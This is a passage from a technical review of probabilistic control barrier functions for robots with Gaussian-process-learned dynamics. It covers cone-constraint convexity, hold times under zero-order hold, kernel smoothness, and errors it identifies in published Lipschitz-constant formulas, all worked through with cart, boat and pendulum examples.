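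The program is convex for any p̃ of at least 0.5. If two actions pass, the action halfway between them has a mean CBC equal to the average of their means, and by the triangle inequality its standard deviation is at most the average of theirs. Since c is not negative, the halfway action also passes, and the same argument covers every other point between the two. The admitted actions therefore form one connected region without dents, so any locally nearest action a solver finds is also the nearest overall. If c were negative, the argument would apply to the rejected actions instead, and admitted actions could lie on both sides of them.

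The boundary of this region is flat when the dynamics are certain and curved when they are uncertain. Suppose the cart gets a second input, u₂, that the controller has never used. Its effect on the cart's velocity along the track has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 per unit of input, independent of f and g. A controller that relied only on the mean would ignore u₂. Under the cone constraint, with the same uncertainty in f and g as before and the first input at −0.2, u₂ must stay between −0.14 and 0.14. A u₂ of 0.5 is allowed only if the first input is −0.38 or lower. The controller can therefore try u₂ in small amounts, and in larger amounts when the first input leaves a larger safety margin.

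Standard solvers solve these programs quickly. Dhiman and colleagues note that the number of iterations grows only logarithmically with the required precision. Long and colleagues measured an average of 0.0109 seconds per solution on a desktop processor, compared with 0.0086 seconds for the corresponding quadratic program.

Dhiman and colleagues also include a goal in the program, using a control Lyapunov function that is zero at a target state and positive elsewhere. They require this function to decrease fast enough with probability p̃, which gives a second cone constraint. The program may violate this soft constraint by an amount δ, with a penalty set by λ. The printed objective contains the length of the sum Ru + √λδ, but Ru and √λδ must be stacked into one vector to match the intended cost ‖Ru‖² + λδ².

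### What changed from the 2019 program

Khojasteh and colleagues had written the test as a pair of conditions:

μ − ζ ≥ 0 and (μ − ζ)² ≥ c²s².

The 2020 paper describes the earlier program as "possibly non-convex". The squared condition can make it non-convex because squaring loses the sign of μ − ζ. For the cart with the old uncertainty, the squared condition alone holds for u ≤ −0.180 and for u ≥ 0.489. Any action in the upper range has at most a 5% chance of reaching the margin. The condition μ ≥ ζ, which here means u ≤ 0.15, removes the upper range.

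Together, the two conditions admit the same actions as the cone constraint whenever p̃ is at least 0.5, so the 2019 controller was no less safe in principle. The cone constraint improves the computation. A solver given the squared condition can't detect that the problem is convex, so it may reject the problem or stop at an action that is not the nearest. With the cone constraint, the solver can prove that it has found the nearest action.

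When h has relative degree one, the CBC is exactly Gaussian and every step of the derivation is reversible, so an action satisfies the cone constraint if and only if it satisfies the chance constraint. Dhiman and colleagues call their cone constraint a conservative approximation of the chance constraint, and warn that a safe action may exist even if the program has no solution. That warning is relevant when the action appears only in a higher derivative of h, because the controller then has to use a bound on the probability.

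### Filters based on confidence intervals

Many safety filters put a confidence interval around the predicted dynamics and require the barrier condition to hold for every value in the interval, without computing a probability for the proposed action. An early example is *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019), which Dhiman and colleagues describe as a design with two layers. One layer is a model-free reinforcement learning policy, which learns from rewards by trial and error without a model of the dynamics. The other is a controller based on barrier functions, which keeps the system safe by guarding against the largest deviation from the estimated dynamics within a high-confidence region bounded by flat faces.

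For a single uncertain quantity, this approach leads to the same inequality as the chance constraint. If the interval for the CBC is μ ± ks, its lowest value is μ − ks, and requiring this value to be at least ζ gives

μ − ζ ≥ ks.

A filter that uses the lower end of an interval differs from the chance constraint only in its multiplier. A two-sided 95% interval has k = 1.96 and leaves 2.5% of the probability below its lower end, so the filter is equivalent to a chance constraint with p̃ = 0.975. For the cart before the new data, this multiplier lowers the limit from −0.180 to about −0.245. Two controllers with a nominal 95% level can therefore admit different actions from the same posterior.

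The difference grows when the filter uses a separate interval for each component of the drift. The worst case is then a corner of a box, where every component has its most harmful value at once. The required allowance is k times the sum of the terms |∂h/∂xᵢ|sᵢ, where sᵢ is the standard deviation of component i. If the errors are independent, the chance constraint requires c times the square root of the sum of the squares of these terms. When the n terms are equal and k = c, the box allowance is √n times as large, or about 3.5 times for a system with twelve state components. This supports the claim by Dhiman and colleagues that a probabilistic constraint is less conservative than a worst-case one.

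Cheng and colleagues studied a setting where only the drift is uncertain, so the allowance is the same for every action and a quadratic program is enough. The same is true of a chance constraint when the input gain is known.

### When the barrier is uncertain too

So far we have assumed that the controller knows h exactly. A robot that detects obstacles with a laser scanner has to estimate h from noisy readings, and an error in h can be as dangerous as an error in the dynamics. Long and colleagues model both h and F as Gaussian processes and derive a constraint for the resulting CBC. *Gaussian Process Implicit Surfaces as Control Barrier Functions for Safe Robot Navigation* (2025) also uses a Gaussian process as the barrier function.

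In the simplest case, the only extra uncertainty is where the track ends. Suppose the end's position has a mean of 1 metre and a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The gradient of h is still exactly −1, so the CBC remains Gaussian and its variance increases by 0.01. The limit drops from −0.180 to −0.220 before the new data on the dynamics, and from 0.068 to −0.034 after them. Removing this extra uncertainty requires a better measurement of the track rather than more measurements of the cart's motion.

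When an obstacle's shape is unknown, the direction of ∇h is also uncertain. The CBC then contains the product of ∇h and F, which is not Gaussian even though both factors are. Long and colleagues show that the mean of the CBC is still linear in ū and its variance is still quadratic. They assume that α(h) = ah, with a constant, and that the errors in h and F are independent. Independence could fail if, for instance, the robot used the same faulty position estimate to map obstacles and to learn its dynamics.

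Since the CBC no longer has a known distribution, the normal quantile doesn't apply. Long and colleagues use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a finite variance: the probability of a value at least t below the mean is at most s²/(s² + t²). Requiring this bound to be no more than 1 − p gives

μ ≥ √(p/(1 − p)) s.

This is also a cone constraint. It omits the margin ζ, and its multiplier at 95% is 4.36 instead of 1.645. If the cart's controller used this multiplier with its original uncertainty and margin, the limit would be −0.787 instead of −0.180. Most of this extra caution would be unnecessary if the distribution were close to Gaussian.

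The paper's formula slightly underestimates the variance because it omits a term. For independent vectors, the variance of an inner product includes the trace of the product of their covariance matrices. If the gradient of h for the cart had a standard deviation of 0.3, the variance of the product of gradient and velocity at u = 0 would be 0.0472, but the formula gives 0.0436. The omission matters little when either uncertainty is small, and the large Cantelli multiplier will often compensate for it.

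Long and colleagues also give a worst-case version for designers who have fixed bounds on the errors instead of distributions. Let e_F, e_h and e_∇h be bounds on the errors in F, h and ∇h, and let a tilde mark an estimate. An action passes if

∇h̃ᵀF̃ū + α(h̃ − e_h) ≥ e_∇h‖F̃ū‖ + e_F(‖∇h̃‖ + e_∇h)‖ū‖.

The right side contains only lengths of vectors that are linear in ū, so this constraint also leads to a second-order cone program. It doesn't require a linear α, and it keeps the product of the two errors, e_F e_∇h. But it adds the worst effect of each error even when those effects can't occur together, so it can reject actions that are safe under every error within the bounds.

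Long and colleagues compared the constraints by simulating a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, following paths among unknown obstacles. They ran each controller ten times in each of ten environments. The table gives the percentage of successful runs at three levels of laser noise. The quadratic program uses only the mean estimates.

| Standard deviation of laser noise | Quadratic program | Probabilistic, p = 0.2 | Probabilistic, p = 0.4 | Probabilistic, p = 0.8 | Worst-case |
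|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 82 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.02 | 65 | 92 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 37 | 72 | 89 | 96 | 100 |

Ignoring the uncertainty made runs fail more often, most of all with the noisiest scanner. More caution also took the robot further from its intended path. In the seventh environment, with a noise of 0.02, the distance between the intended and actual paths was 0.462 for the quadratic program, 0.593 for p = 0.8 and 0.737 for the worst-case controller. But the quadratic program succeeded in only half of its runs there.

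The good results for p = 0.2 and p = 0.4 are less surprising given that the values of p greatly understate how cautious the controllers were. The Cantelli multipliers for p = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 are 0.5, 0.82 and 2, which would correspond to probabilities of 69%, 79% and 98% for a Gaussian CBC. These probabilities also apply to a single check of the barrier condition, whereas the table counts whole runs.

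The simulation tested the form of the constraint more than the Gaussian process. Long and colleagues estimated the means and variances with neural networks, by randomly switching off units and measuring how much the predictions varied. They trained the dynamics model beforehand on 40,000 short sequences of random commands, so the robot did not have to learn its dynamics through safe exploration. At the highest noise level, the average error in the estimated obstacle boundaries was 0.046, but the network estimated this error as 0.024. The normal quantile would have relied on that estimate being right, while the larger Cantelli multiplier may have made up for part of the underestimate.

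## How long can an admitted action be held before it is checked again?

The chance constraint is checked at one state, but the state starts to change as soon as the controller applies the action. Suppose the boat is two metres from the line and moves downstream at 1 metre per second relative to the bank, the fastest its barrier condition allows there. The permitted speed falls as the boat nears the line, so if the boat keeps its speed, the CBC turns negative at once and the boat crosses the line after two seconds. A controller that revised its action continuously would keep slowing the boat as it approached. A digital controller instead holds each action constant for an interval before computing the next, which is called a zero-order hold.

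The margin ζ is large enough only if the CBC can't fall by more than ζ before the next check, so how long an action can be held depends on how fast the CBC can fall.

### Deriving the hold time

Let ẋₖ be the rate at which the state changes just after the check. The derivation takes as given a Lipschitz constant L for the dynamics under the held action: at two states a distance r apart, the values of ẋ differ by at most Lr. (L comes from the kernel, and the available formula for it is very loose.)

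The first step bounds how far the state can drift. Let r(s) be its distance from the starting point after s seconds. This distance grows no faster than the current speed, which is at most the initial speed plus Lr, so ṙ ≤ ‖ẋₖ‖ + Lr. Since r starts at zero, it follows that

r(s) ≤ (‖ẋₖ‖/L)(e^(Ls) − 1).

The growth is exponential because the speed may rise as the state moves away. Yang, Belta and Tron (2019) proved this bound for known dynamics in *Self-triggered Control for Safety Critical Systems using Control Barrier Functions*.

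The second step bounds how much the drift can change the CBC, which is ∇h·ẋ + α(h). Let L_h be the maximum norm of ∇h along the path, and L_α the Lipschitz constant of α. The change in ẋ alters the first term by at most L_h L r. Since h changes by at most L_h r, the second term changes by at most L_α L_h r. The total change in the CBC is therefore at most (L + L_α)L_h r.

The last step requires this change to be no more than ζ. Substituting the drift bound and solving for the time gives the result that Dhiman and colleagues state:

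τ ≤ (1/L) ln(1 + Lζ/((L + L_α)L_h‖ẋₖ‖)).

For the cart on its track, h = 1 − x and α(h) = h, so L_h and L_α are both 1. If ζ = 0.05, L = 2 per second and the cart moves at 0.3 metres per second, the fraction is 0.1/0.9 and the hold time is about 0.053 seconds. The cart travels at most 1.7 centimetres in that time. The cart could use up the whole margin if its speed rose by the full 2 metres per second for each metre travelled, so the bound here is no stricter than L requires.

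| L (per second) | Hold time (s) | Checks per second |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.167 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.053 | 19 |
| 20 | 0.0074 | 136 |
| 200 | 0.0008 | 1,300 |

For large L the hold time is nearly proportional to 1/L, so an estimate of L that is a hundred times too high requires almost a hundred times as many checks. The computer may not finish one check before the next is due. At L = 200 it has 0.0008 seconds for each check, but Yang and colleagues needed about 0.0019 seconds to solve each of their quadratic programs, and the cone programs of Long and colleagues took even longer.

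Such short intervals also make speeds computed from successive positions useless as training data, because over 0.0008 seconds, position errors of 1 centimetre produce a speed error of about 18 metres per second. The controller could compare readings further apart, but the action may have changed between them.

### The speed and the gradient

The formula uses the true speed ‖ẋₖ‖ under the newly chosen action, and the controller has only a probability distribution for that speed. At the cart's original limit of −0.18, the expected velocity of 0.02 metres per second and L = 2 give a hold time of about half a second. But the velocity has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres per second. If the true velocity is 0.35 metres per second, the highest forward velocity at which the CBC still reaches 0.05, the hold time is only 0.045 seconds.

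The controller can use 0.35 as a safe limit on the cart's forward speed, because the check already covers that case. A machine with several state components has no such limit, because the CBC restricts only the part of the velocity that reduces h. Its controller needs a separate bound on the speed and must account for the probability that this bound fails.

A smaller difficulty is that L_h is a maximum over the path during the hold, but the length of the hold depends on L_h. Dhiman and colleagues avoid this circularity for their car-like vehicle by taking the maximum over a small box around the current state, 0.2 units wide in each position coordinate and π/50 radians in orientation. The resulting hold time is valid only if the vehicle can't leave the box during that time, which the controller can verify with the drift bound.

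The second step of the derivation has a gap when h is curved, because it accounts for the change in ẋ but not the change in ∇h. This makes no difference for the cart, whose gradient is always −1. Suppose instead that a robot must stay inside a circle of radius 1 metre, with h = 1 − ‖x‖² and α(h) = 0.1h, and that it leaves the centre at a constant velocity of 0.3 metres per second. The CBC starts at 0.1, so we set ζ = 0.1. Because the velocity is constant, L can be arbitrarily close to zero, and with L_h = 2 the formula allows a hold of 1.67 seconds. However, the CBC reaches zero after 0.54 seconds. The robot is still well inside the circle then, but it no longer satisfies the condition that the formula is supposed to preserve.

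The fix is to add L_∇h‖ẋₖ‖ to the factor (L + L_α)L_h, where L_∇h is a Lipschitz constant of ∇h. For the robot, L_∇h = 2, and the added term reduces the hold time to 0.42 seconds. The theorem by Khojasteh and colleagues also omits this term. The omission affects the vehicle simulation too, because h contains the squared distance to a circular obstacle. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Breeden, Garg and Panagou, 2021) avoids the problem for known dynamics by using Lipschitz constants of the products ∇h·f and ∇h·g, which account for changes in both ∇h and the dynamics.

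### What a larger margin costs

A larger ζ lengthens the hold time but makes the test stricter. The table shows both effects for the cart before the new data, with p̃ = 0.95. The hold times assume a speed of 0.3 metres per second.

| Margin ζ | Hold time at L = 2 (s) | Hold time at L = 200 (s) | Largest admitted u (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.0002 | −0.140 |
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.0008 | −0.180 |
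| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.0014 | −0.231 |
| 0.2 | 0.184 | 0.0025 | −0.334 |

With ζ = 0.2, the cart has to back away at an expected 0.13 metres per second even though it is still 40 centimetres from the end of the track. This might be acceptable for a slow computer when L = 2, but when L = 200 the same restriction allows an action to be held for only 2.5 milliseconds.

The margin also keeps the cart out of part of the safe set. Even with perfectly known dynamics, the test CBC ≥ ζ stops the cart where α(h) = ζ, which is 5 centimetres from the end for ζ = 0.05. Breeden and colleagues call the amount added to the condition the controller margin and the lost space the physical margin.

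A steeper α reduces the lost space, but it also raises L_α, so the controller needs a larger ζ for the same hold time. If the cart's α(h) is 10h instead of h, a hold of 0.053 seconds requires ζ = 0.2, and the cart stops 2 centimetres from the end. However steep α is, the lost space stays above 1.7 centimetres, the distance the cart might drift during one hold.

The margin ζ can differ from check to check. If an action passes by more than the required margin, the controller can use a ζ as large as μ − c(p̃)s in the hold-time formula. For the cart at u = −0.3, this upper limit is 0.167, which at L = 2 and the same speed of 0.3 gives a hold of 0.158 seconds instead of 0.053. A replacement for a rejected action usually only just meets the required margin, so its hold time would be zero if that margin were zero.

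### Combining the two probabilities

The guarantee for an interval depends on two events: the CBC is at least ζ at the check, and L is a valid Lipschitz constant. The first has a probability of at least p̃. The second has a probability of at least 1 − δ_L, where δ_L is the chance that L fails. If both occur, the CBC stays non-negative during the whole interval. Dhiman and colleagues multiply the two probabilities:

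p = p̃(1 − δ_L).

A designer who wants p = 0.95 with δ_L = 0.01 therefore sets p̃ to about 0.9596, which raises the multiplier c(p̃) only slightly, from 1.645 to 1.746. But δ_L has to be less than 1 − p. With δ_L = 0.05, the required p̃ would be 1, and no action with any uncertainty could pass.

Reducing δ_L requires a larger L, which shortens the hold. In the earlier formulation by Khojasteh and colleagues, the designer picks L first, and the probability that L is a valid bound is at least 1 − e^(−bL) for some positive constant b.

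Multiplying the probabilities is justified if the two events are independent, or if each makes the other more likely. The proof establishes neither condition. Independence is doubtful because both events concern the same random function, and a function that changes unusually fast may also have an unusual value at the current state.

The union bound needs no such assumption. In the worst case the two failures never happen together, so their probabilities add up, and the probability that neither happens is

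1 − (1 − p̃) − δ_L = p̃ − δ_L.

With p̃ = 0.9596 and δ_L = 0.01, the union bound gives 0.9496, about 0.0004 below the 0.95 that multiplication gives. The difference is always δ_L(1 − p̃), which is tiny when both failures are rare. Setting p̃ to 0.96 brings the union bound up to 0.95 and raises the multiplier only to 1.751. Dhiman and colleagues already use a union bound elsewhere in the derivation, to combine the limits on the partial derivatives that make up L. With either formula, p applies to one interval, not to a series of them.

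### Self-triggered, fixed-rate and event-triggered control

A self-triggered controller computes in advance when it must next check. It can leave its sensors and processor idle until then, and it checks more often when the state changes quickly. Yang and colleagues applied this idea to control barrier functions for systems with known dynamics. At each update, their controller calculates a lower bound on the future value of the barrier condition and finds the time at which that bound reaches zero, which they call the safe period. The controller must also approach a target, so it computes a second time limit for that progress and uses the shorter of the two.

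Yang and colleagues tested the self-triggered controller in a simulation of an object whose acceleration it controlled. The object started at position 6 with a velocity of 5 and had to reach −7 without going below −10. A controller that updated every 0.75 seconds crossed the limit between the third and fourth seconds. The self-triggered controller stayed within it, updating more often near the limit and about every 0.32 seconds near the target. A fixed interval can therefore be too long, but they reported only one, and a shorter one might have been safe too.

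Khojasteh and colleagues extended self-triggering to learned dynamics by making L hold with a stated probability. The more recent *HJB-based online safety-embedded critic learning for uncertain systems with self-triggered mechanism* (2025) also combines self-triggering with barrier functions. The vehicle simulations by Dhiman and colleagues are a weaker test of self-triggering than one might expect from the theory, because they list a fixed interval of 0.01 seconds among the controller's settings and evaluate the hold-time formula separately, with ζ = 0.01 and δ_L = 0.0001.

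Many digital controllers run at a fixed rate, because their hardware and software already do. The designer then knows the interval T and has to find the margin. The same exponential bound works in reverse, with the highest speed anywhere in the safe set in place of the current speed. Breeden and colleagues improve on this in two ways. A state that never moves faster than Δ can't drift further than TΔ, so the exponential is unnecessary. They also show that the controller can protect h directly, without keeping the CBC non-negative between checks. If ḣ falls at a rate of at most η, then after s seconds h is at least

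h + ḣs − ½ηs²,

and a margin of ½Tη is enough.

For the cart with L = 2, a top speed of 0.3 metres per second and T = 0.053 seconds, the margin is 0.050 with the exponential bound, 0.047 with the linear drift bound and at most 0.016 with the direct method. Breeden and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot avoiding obstacles and a spacecraft changing its orientation. Their conditions let these systems complete tasks in cases where the earlier margin failed. Their proofs assume known dynamics. With a learned model, ḣ is still Gaussian when h has relative degree one, so a chance constraint could use the smaller margin if the designer had a probabilistic bound on η.

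*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) also uses a fixed interval, but it constrains the value of h at the next check, with a small margin for the time in between, so the controller must predict the state at that check. A designer can also omit the margin and accept a small violation. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that the state stays in a slightly enlarged set if the error caused by holding the action is small enough. It relies on frequent sampling to keep that error small.

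An event-triggered controller monitors the state during the hold and computes a new action when a condition on the state requires it. It therefore doesn't have to assume the worst drift that L permits, but its sensors must run all the time. (Some learning controllers also use events to decide when to collect data.) Taylor, Ong and colleagues (2020), in *Safety-Critical Event Triggered Control via Input-to-State Safe Barrier Functions*, found that event-triggering rules designed for stability can fail when applied directly to safety. The time between events may have no positive minimum, so the controller would have to react faster than any hardware can. They give a counterexample and a modified rule that guarantees a minimum time. In the self-triggered formula, a fixed positive ζ also guarantees a minimum time, provided that L, L_h and the speed have upper limits.

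## What does the constraint assume about the smoothness of the kernel?

The hold time depends on a Lipschitz constant L for the dynamics. Because the dynamics are unknown, L has to come from the Gaussian process, whose kernel determines how steep the sampled functions can be. The guarantee therefore requires a kernel whose samples have a Lipschitz constant, and a value for that constant. It also requires the real machine to be about as smooth as the samples, which no choice of kernel can ensure.

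### Why the dynamics need a Lipschitz constant

Without a Lipschitz constant, the equation of motion can have several solutions from the same state. Suppose the cart stands at 0.6 metres and its speed under the held action is √d, where d is the distance in metres it has moved from there. The cart satisfies this equation if it stays put, but also if it has moved d = t²/4 after t seconds, since its speed is then t/2, which equals √d. In the second solution, the CBC turns negative after 0.61 seconds and the cart reaches the end of the track after 1.26 seconds. The function √d is continuous, but it is infinitely steep at d = 0, so no L bounds its slope.

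The theorem of Khojasteh and colleagues excludes a speed of zero at the check. They remark that this exclusion does no harm, because a safe state that doesn't change stays safe. That reasoning relies on the equation having only one solution. It fails for the cart above, which may roll away even though its speed at the check is zero.

A jump in the dynamics causes a different problem. Dhiman and colleagues warn that without the Lipschitz assumption, a system could move instantaneously from a safe state with a large margin to an unsafe one. A state with finite velocity can't jump this way, but its velocity can change instantly. If the cart rolls onto a stretch of track where the drift is 1 metre per second higher, its CBC drops by 1 at that point. A margin ζ smaller than 1 can't cover the drop, however short the hold.

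### The assumption in the 2019 paper

Khojasteh and colleagues assume that, while the controller holds an action u,

P(‖F(x(t))ū − F(xₖ)ū‖ ≤ L‖x(t) − xₖ‖ throughout the hold) ≥ 1 − e^(−bL),

where xₖ is the state at the check. The inequality compares the dynamics only with their value at xₖ. This is enough to bound the drift of the state, but a unique solution requires a bound between every pair of nearby states. The authors cover that separately by assuming that the samples are locally Lipschitz with high probability.

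The assumption is weaker than the exponential suggests, because it only requires that some positive b exist for each L, so b may change with L. If a particular L held with a probability of only 1%, b = 0.01/L would satisfy the formula. The formula restricts the dynamics only if one b works for every L above some value. A designer would also need to know b to use the formula, and the assumption doesn't give its value.

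Khojasteh and colleagues state that the assumption is valid for a large class of Gaussian processes, such as those with stationary kernels that are four times differentiable. (A stationary kernel depends only on the difference between two states.) They give the squared exponential and some Matérn kernels as examples, and warn that very erratic samples may violate the assumption. They cite Ghosal and Roy's 2006 paper on Gaussian process priors and Shekhar and Javidi's 2018 paper on bandit problems for the kernel classes. They also cite a similar assumption that Srinivas and co-workers made in 2010, in work on optimising an unknown function.

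Srinivas and co-workers' version has a faster-falling tail, limiting the probability that a partial derivative exceeds L somewhere in the region to a·e^(−(L/b)²), with constants a and b. If a = 1 and the bound gives a 1% probability of exceeding L, doubling L squares that probability under an exponential tail, to one in ten thousand, and raises it to the fourth power under a Gaussian tail, to one in a hundred million. Since Gaussian process theory supports the Gaussian tail, the 2019 assumption is weaker than it needs to be at large L. That makes it safer to rely on, but a designer using it would have to choose a larger L than necessary.

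The justification applies to stationary kernels, but the posterior kernel is not stationary after the first measurement, because uncertainty is lower near the data. This doesn't affect whether samples are smooth, because a property that prior samples have with probability one still has probability one after a finite number of noisy measurements. The numerical constant does change, so b (or L) has to come from the posterior.

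### How a kernel determines the slope of its samples

Take a stationary kernel k(r) in one dimension, where r is the distance between two points. The variance of the difference between the function's values at these points is

E[(f(x + r) − f(x))²] = 2(k(0) − k(r)).

Dividing the mean squared difference by r² gives the mean squared slope between the points. If the kernel is rounded at zero distance, so that k(r) ≈ k(0) − ½cr², the mean squared slope tends to c as the points approach each other. The constant c = −k″(0) is the variance of the function's derivative. For the current in the boat's channel, with a squared exponential kernel, σ_f = 1 and ℓ = 2, c is σ_f²/ℓ² = 0.25, so the current typically changes by 0.5 metres per second per metre.

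If the kernel has a sharp peak at zero, k(r) ≈ k(0) − c|r|, the process has no derivative, because the mean squared slope between two points separated by r is 2c/|r|, which grows without limit as r approaches zero.

A finite average slope doesn't guarantee that every sample is differentiable. *Sample Path Regularity of Gaussian Processes from the Covariance Kernel* (Da Costa, Pförtner and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions on the kernel that do. If a kernel depends only on distance, and its derivative of order 2n exists and is locally Lipschitz, then its samples are n times continuously differentiable. For samples with one continuous derivative, a locally Lipschitz second derivative of the kernel is therefore enough. A kernel can't be rougher at other distances than it is at zero, so a designer has to check these conditions only near zero. *Sobolev regularity of Gaussian random fields* (2022)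 gives a similar criterion, also at zero distance, for the weak derivatives often used in the theory of differential equations.

### Four common kernels

The Matérn family has a parameter ν that sets the smoothness. At ν = 1/2 the kernel is σ_f² e^(−r/ℓ), with a sharp peak at zero. The next two common members multiply an exponential by a polynomial:

ν = 3/2: σ_f²(1 + z)e^(−z), with z = √3 r/ℓ

ν = 5/2: σ_f²(1 + z + z²/3)e^(−z), with z = √5 r/ℓ.

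As ν grows, the family approaches the squared exponential.

| Kernel | Derivatives of k at zero distance | Four times differentiable? | Continuous derivatives of a sample | Samples Lipschitz on a bounded region? | Variance of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn 1/2 | None | No | None | No | Infinite |
| Matérn 3/2 | 2 | No | 1 | Yes | 3σ_f²/ℓ² |
| Matérn 5/2 | 4 | Yes | 2 | Yes | 5σ_f²/(3ℓ²) |
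| Squared exponential | All | Yes | All | Yes | σ_f²/ℓ² |

The Matérn 3/2 kernel settles whether four derivatives are necessary. Near zero distance it equals

σ_f²(1 − 3r²/(2ℓ²) + √3|r|³/ℓ³ − …).

The term |r|³ has two continuous derivatives, but its third derivative jumps from −6 to 6 at zero, so the kernel fails the four-derivative condition. The kernel's second derivative is still Lipschitz, which makes its samples continuously differentiable by the result of Da Costa and colleagues. A continuously differentiable function is Lipschitz on any closed, bounded interval or box. The largest slope of a Matérn 3/2 sample on such a region also has a Gaussian tail. Khojasteh and colleagues' condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

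The condition excludes every Matérn kernel with ν between 1 and 2, even though their samples have one continuous derivative. This matters to a designer who wants the roughest model that still supports a hold time.

Checking that the kernel itself is Lipschitz is also not enough, because its samples may not be. The Matérn 1/2 kernel is Lipschitz, since its slope is at most σ_f²/ℓ in magnitude, but its samples have no finite slope anywhere.

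### Computing a constant from the kernel

Dhiman and colleagues replaced the unknown b with a formula for L. They adapted the formula from *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2019), which treats a function with one output and a prior mean of zero.

The derivation starts from the fact that a partial derivative of a sample is itself a sample from a Gaussian process, whose kernel is the mixed second derivative of k. A Lipschitz constant then follows from a bound on the largest value of this derivative process. Let s be its largest standard deviation in the region, D the largest distance between two states there, and L_∂ the Lipschitz constant of its kernel. By counting how many small balls it takes to cover the region, Lederer and colleagues show that the average of the largest value is at most

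12√(6n) max{s, √(D L_∂)},

where n is the number of state components. The Borell–TIS inequality, a standard result on the maxima of Gaussian processes, says that the largest value exceeds its average by c or more with a probability of at most e^(−c²/(2s²)). Setting this probability to δ_L/(2n) covers both signs of all n derivatives, and gives c = s√(2 ln(2n/δ_L)). The sum of the two terms bounds one partial derivative, and the length of the vector of these bounds is a Lipschitz constant.

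The dynamics have n outputs, so Dhiman and colleagues need a bound for each of the n² partial derivatives. For output i and coordinate j it is

L_ij = √(2 ln(2n²/δ_L)) s_ij + 12√(6n) max{s_ij, √(D A_ii L_j)},

with L_j the Lipschitz constant of the derivative kernel for coordinate j. The standard deviations depend on the action, so the controller can compute L only after it has picked one, and a large, untested action will usually get a shorter hold.

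For the boat's current, with the squared exponential kernel, a channel 10 metres long and δ_L = 0.01, s is 0.5 and L_∂ is 0.17. The first term is then 1.6 per second and the second is 38.6, so L = 40.2. Rice's formula, which gives the expected number of times a smooth Gaussian process crosses a given level, implies that the slope of the current stays below 1.7 per second along the whole channel with 99% probability. The computed constant is therefore valid, but about 24 times too large. If the boat moves at 1 metre per second with ζ = 0.05, the larger constant cuts its hold time from 22 milliseconds to 1.2 milliseconds.

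Accepting more risk barely lowers L, because δ_L appears only in the small term. Raising δ_L from 0.01 to 0.5 lowers L from 40.2 to 39.4. Shrinking the region lowers L more, but once the region is shorter than about 1.4 metres, s is the larger quantity in the maximum and L can't fall below 16.3.

Lederer and colleagues require continuous derivatives of the kernel up to fourth order, but the calculation uses only L_∂, so it also works for the Matérn 3/2 kernel, whose derivative kernel has a sharp peak but a finite Lipschitz constant. The result for the boat is 109 per second.

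A loose L did little harm in the original application. Lederer and colleagues used L, multiplied by the grid spacing, to extend a bound on the model's error from the points of a grid to the states between them. A finer grid compensates for a large L, and the multiplier on the standard deviation grows at most logarithmically as the spacing shrinks. For the boat, making the grid 24 times finer than 1 centimetre raises this multiplier only from 4.8 to 5.4. A finer grid can't offset the effect of a large L on the hold time, which is nearly proportional to 1/L.

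### Two errors in the printed formula

To combine the n² bounds into one constant, Dhiman and colleagues print

L = √((1/n²) Σ L_ij²),

with the sum over all i and j. Because of the factor 1/n², this is not always an upper bound. Suppose a system has two state components, and each changes at three times its own value. The partial derivatives are 3, 0, 0 and 3, and the true Lipschitz constant is 3. The formula gives √(18/4), or 2.1.

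The error comes from a step in the proof that bounds the change in output i by L_ij times the change in coordinate j, for every j separately. That would mean an output can't change if any one coordinate stays the same. The correct inequality adds up the contributions of all the coordinates and gives √(Σ L_ij²), which is 4.2 in the example. Lederer and colleagues use this norm. The printed constant is n times smaller, so for the car-like vehicle, which has three state components, the correct value would be three times as large.

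The second error is that Dhiman and colleagues apply the theorem of Lederer and colleagues, which is for a process with a mean of zero, to the posterior, whose mean is M_k(x)ū. The slope of a posterior sample is the slope of the mean plus a random part, and the formula bounds only the random part. As the data accumulate, the random part shrinks and the printed L tends to zero, even though the slope of the real dynamics does not.

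The paper's pendulum has g = 10 and l = 1, so its angular acceleration changes by up to 10 per second squared for each radian. In a small region, with δ_L = 0.0001 and the same s for all four partial derivatives, the printed formula gives a Lipschitz constant of about 46 times s, which is below 10 when s is less than 0.22. A controller that has learned the pendulum well would then use a Lipschitz constant that is too small and hold its actions for too long.

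To repair the formula, the controller can add the largest slope of the posterior mean to each L_ij. The mean is a known function, and Lederer and colleagues bound its Lipschitz constant by

L_k √N ‖(K + σ_n²I)⁻¹y‖,

where L_k is the Lipschitz constant of the kernel and N the number of measurements. After the boat's single reading at 6 metres, this equals 0.24 per second, which is exactly the steepest slope of the mean. With more data the bound becomes loose, because it can grow in proportion to N. *Episodic Gaussian Process-Based Learning Control with Vanishing Tracking Errors* (2023) also keeps the two constants apart: it derives one for the unknown function from the prior and bounds the one for the posterior mean separately. Lederer and colleagues criticise earlier work by González and co-workers for the reverse omission. That work took its Lipschitz constant from the posterior mean alone,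 and so underestimated how steep a sample can be.

Early in learning, neither error is likely to matter much, because s is large and the bounds L_ij are so loose that dividing them by three still leaves a large surplus. Both errors become more dangerous as the model improves.

### The constant in the vehicle simulation

Dhiman and colleagues compared the formula with a numerical estimate for their simulated vehicle over 200 time steps. At each step they sampled the partial derivatives of the learned dynamics on a grid of 10 × 10 × 10 points in a small box around the current state, and took the maximum. The two curves had the same shape, but the formula gave a constant that was higher by "a couple orders of magnitude", or "a few" in another passage.

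Much of this gap comes from the constants in the formula. With three state components and δ_L = 0.0001, each L_ij is at least 56 times the standard deviation of the derivative it bounds, but a sampled slope rarely exceeds four or five standard deviations. The second term dominates for the boat, and Dhiman and colleagues observed the same in their simulation.

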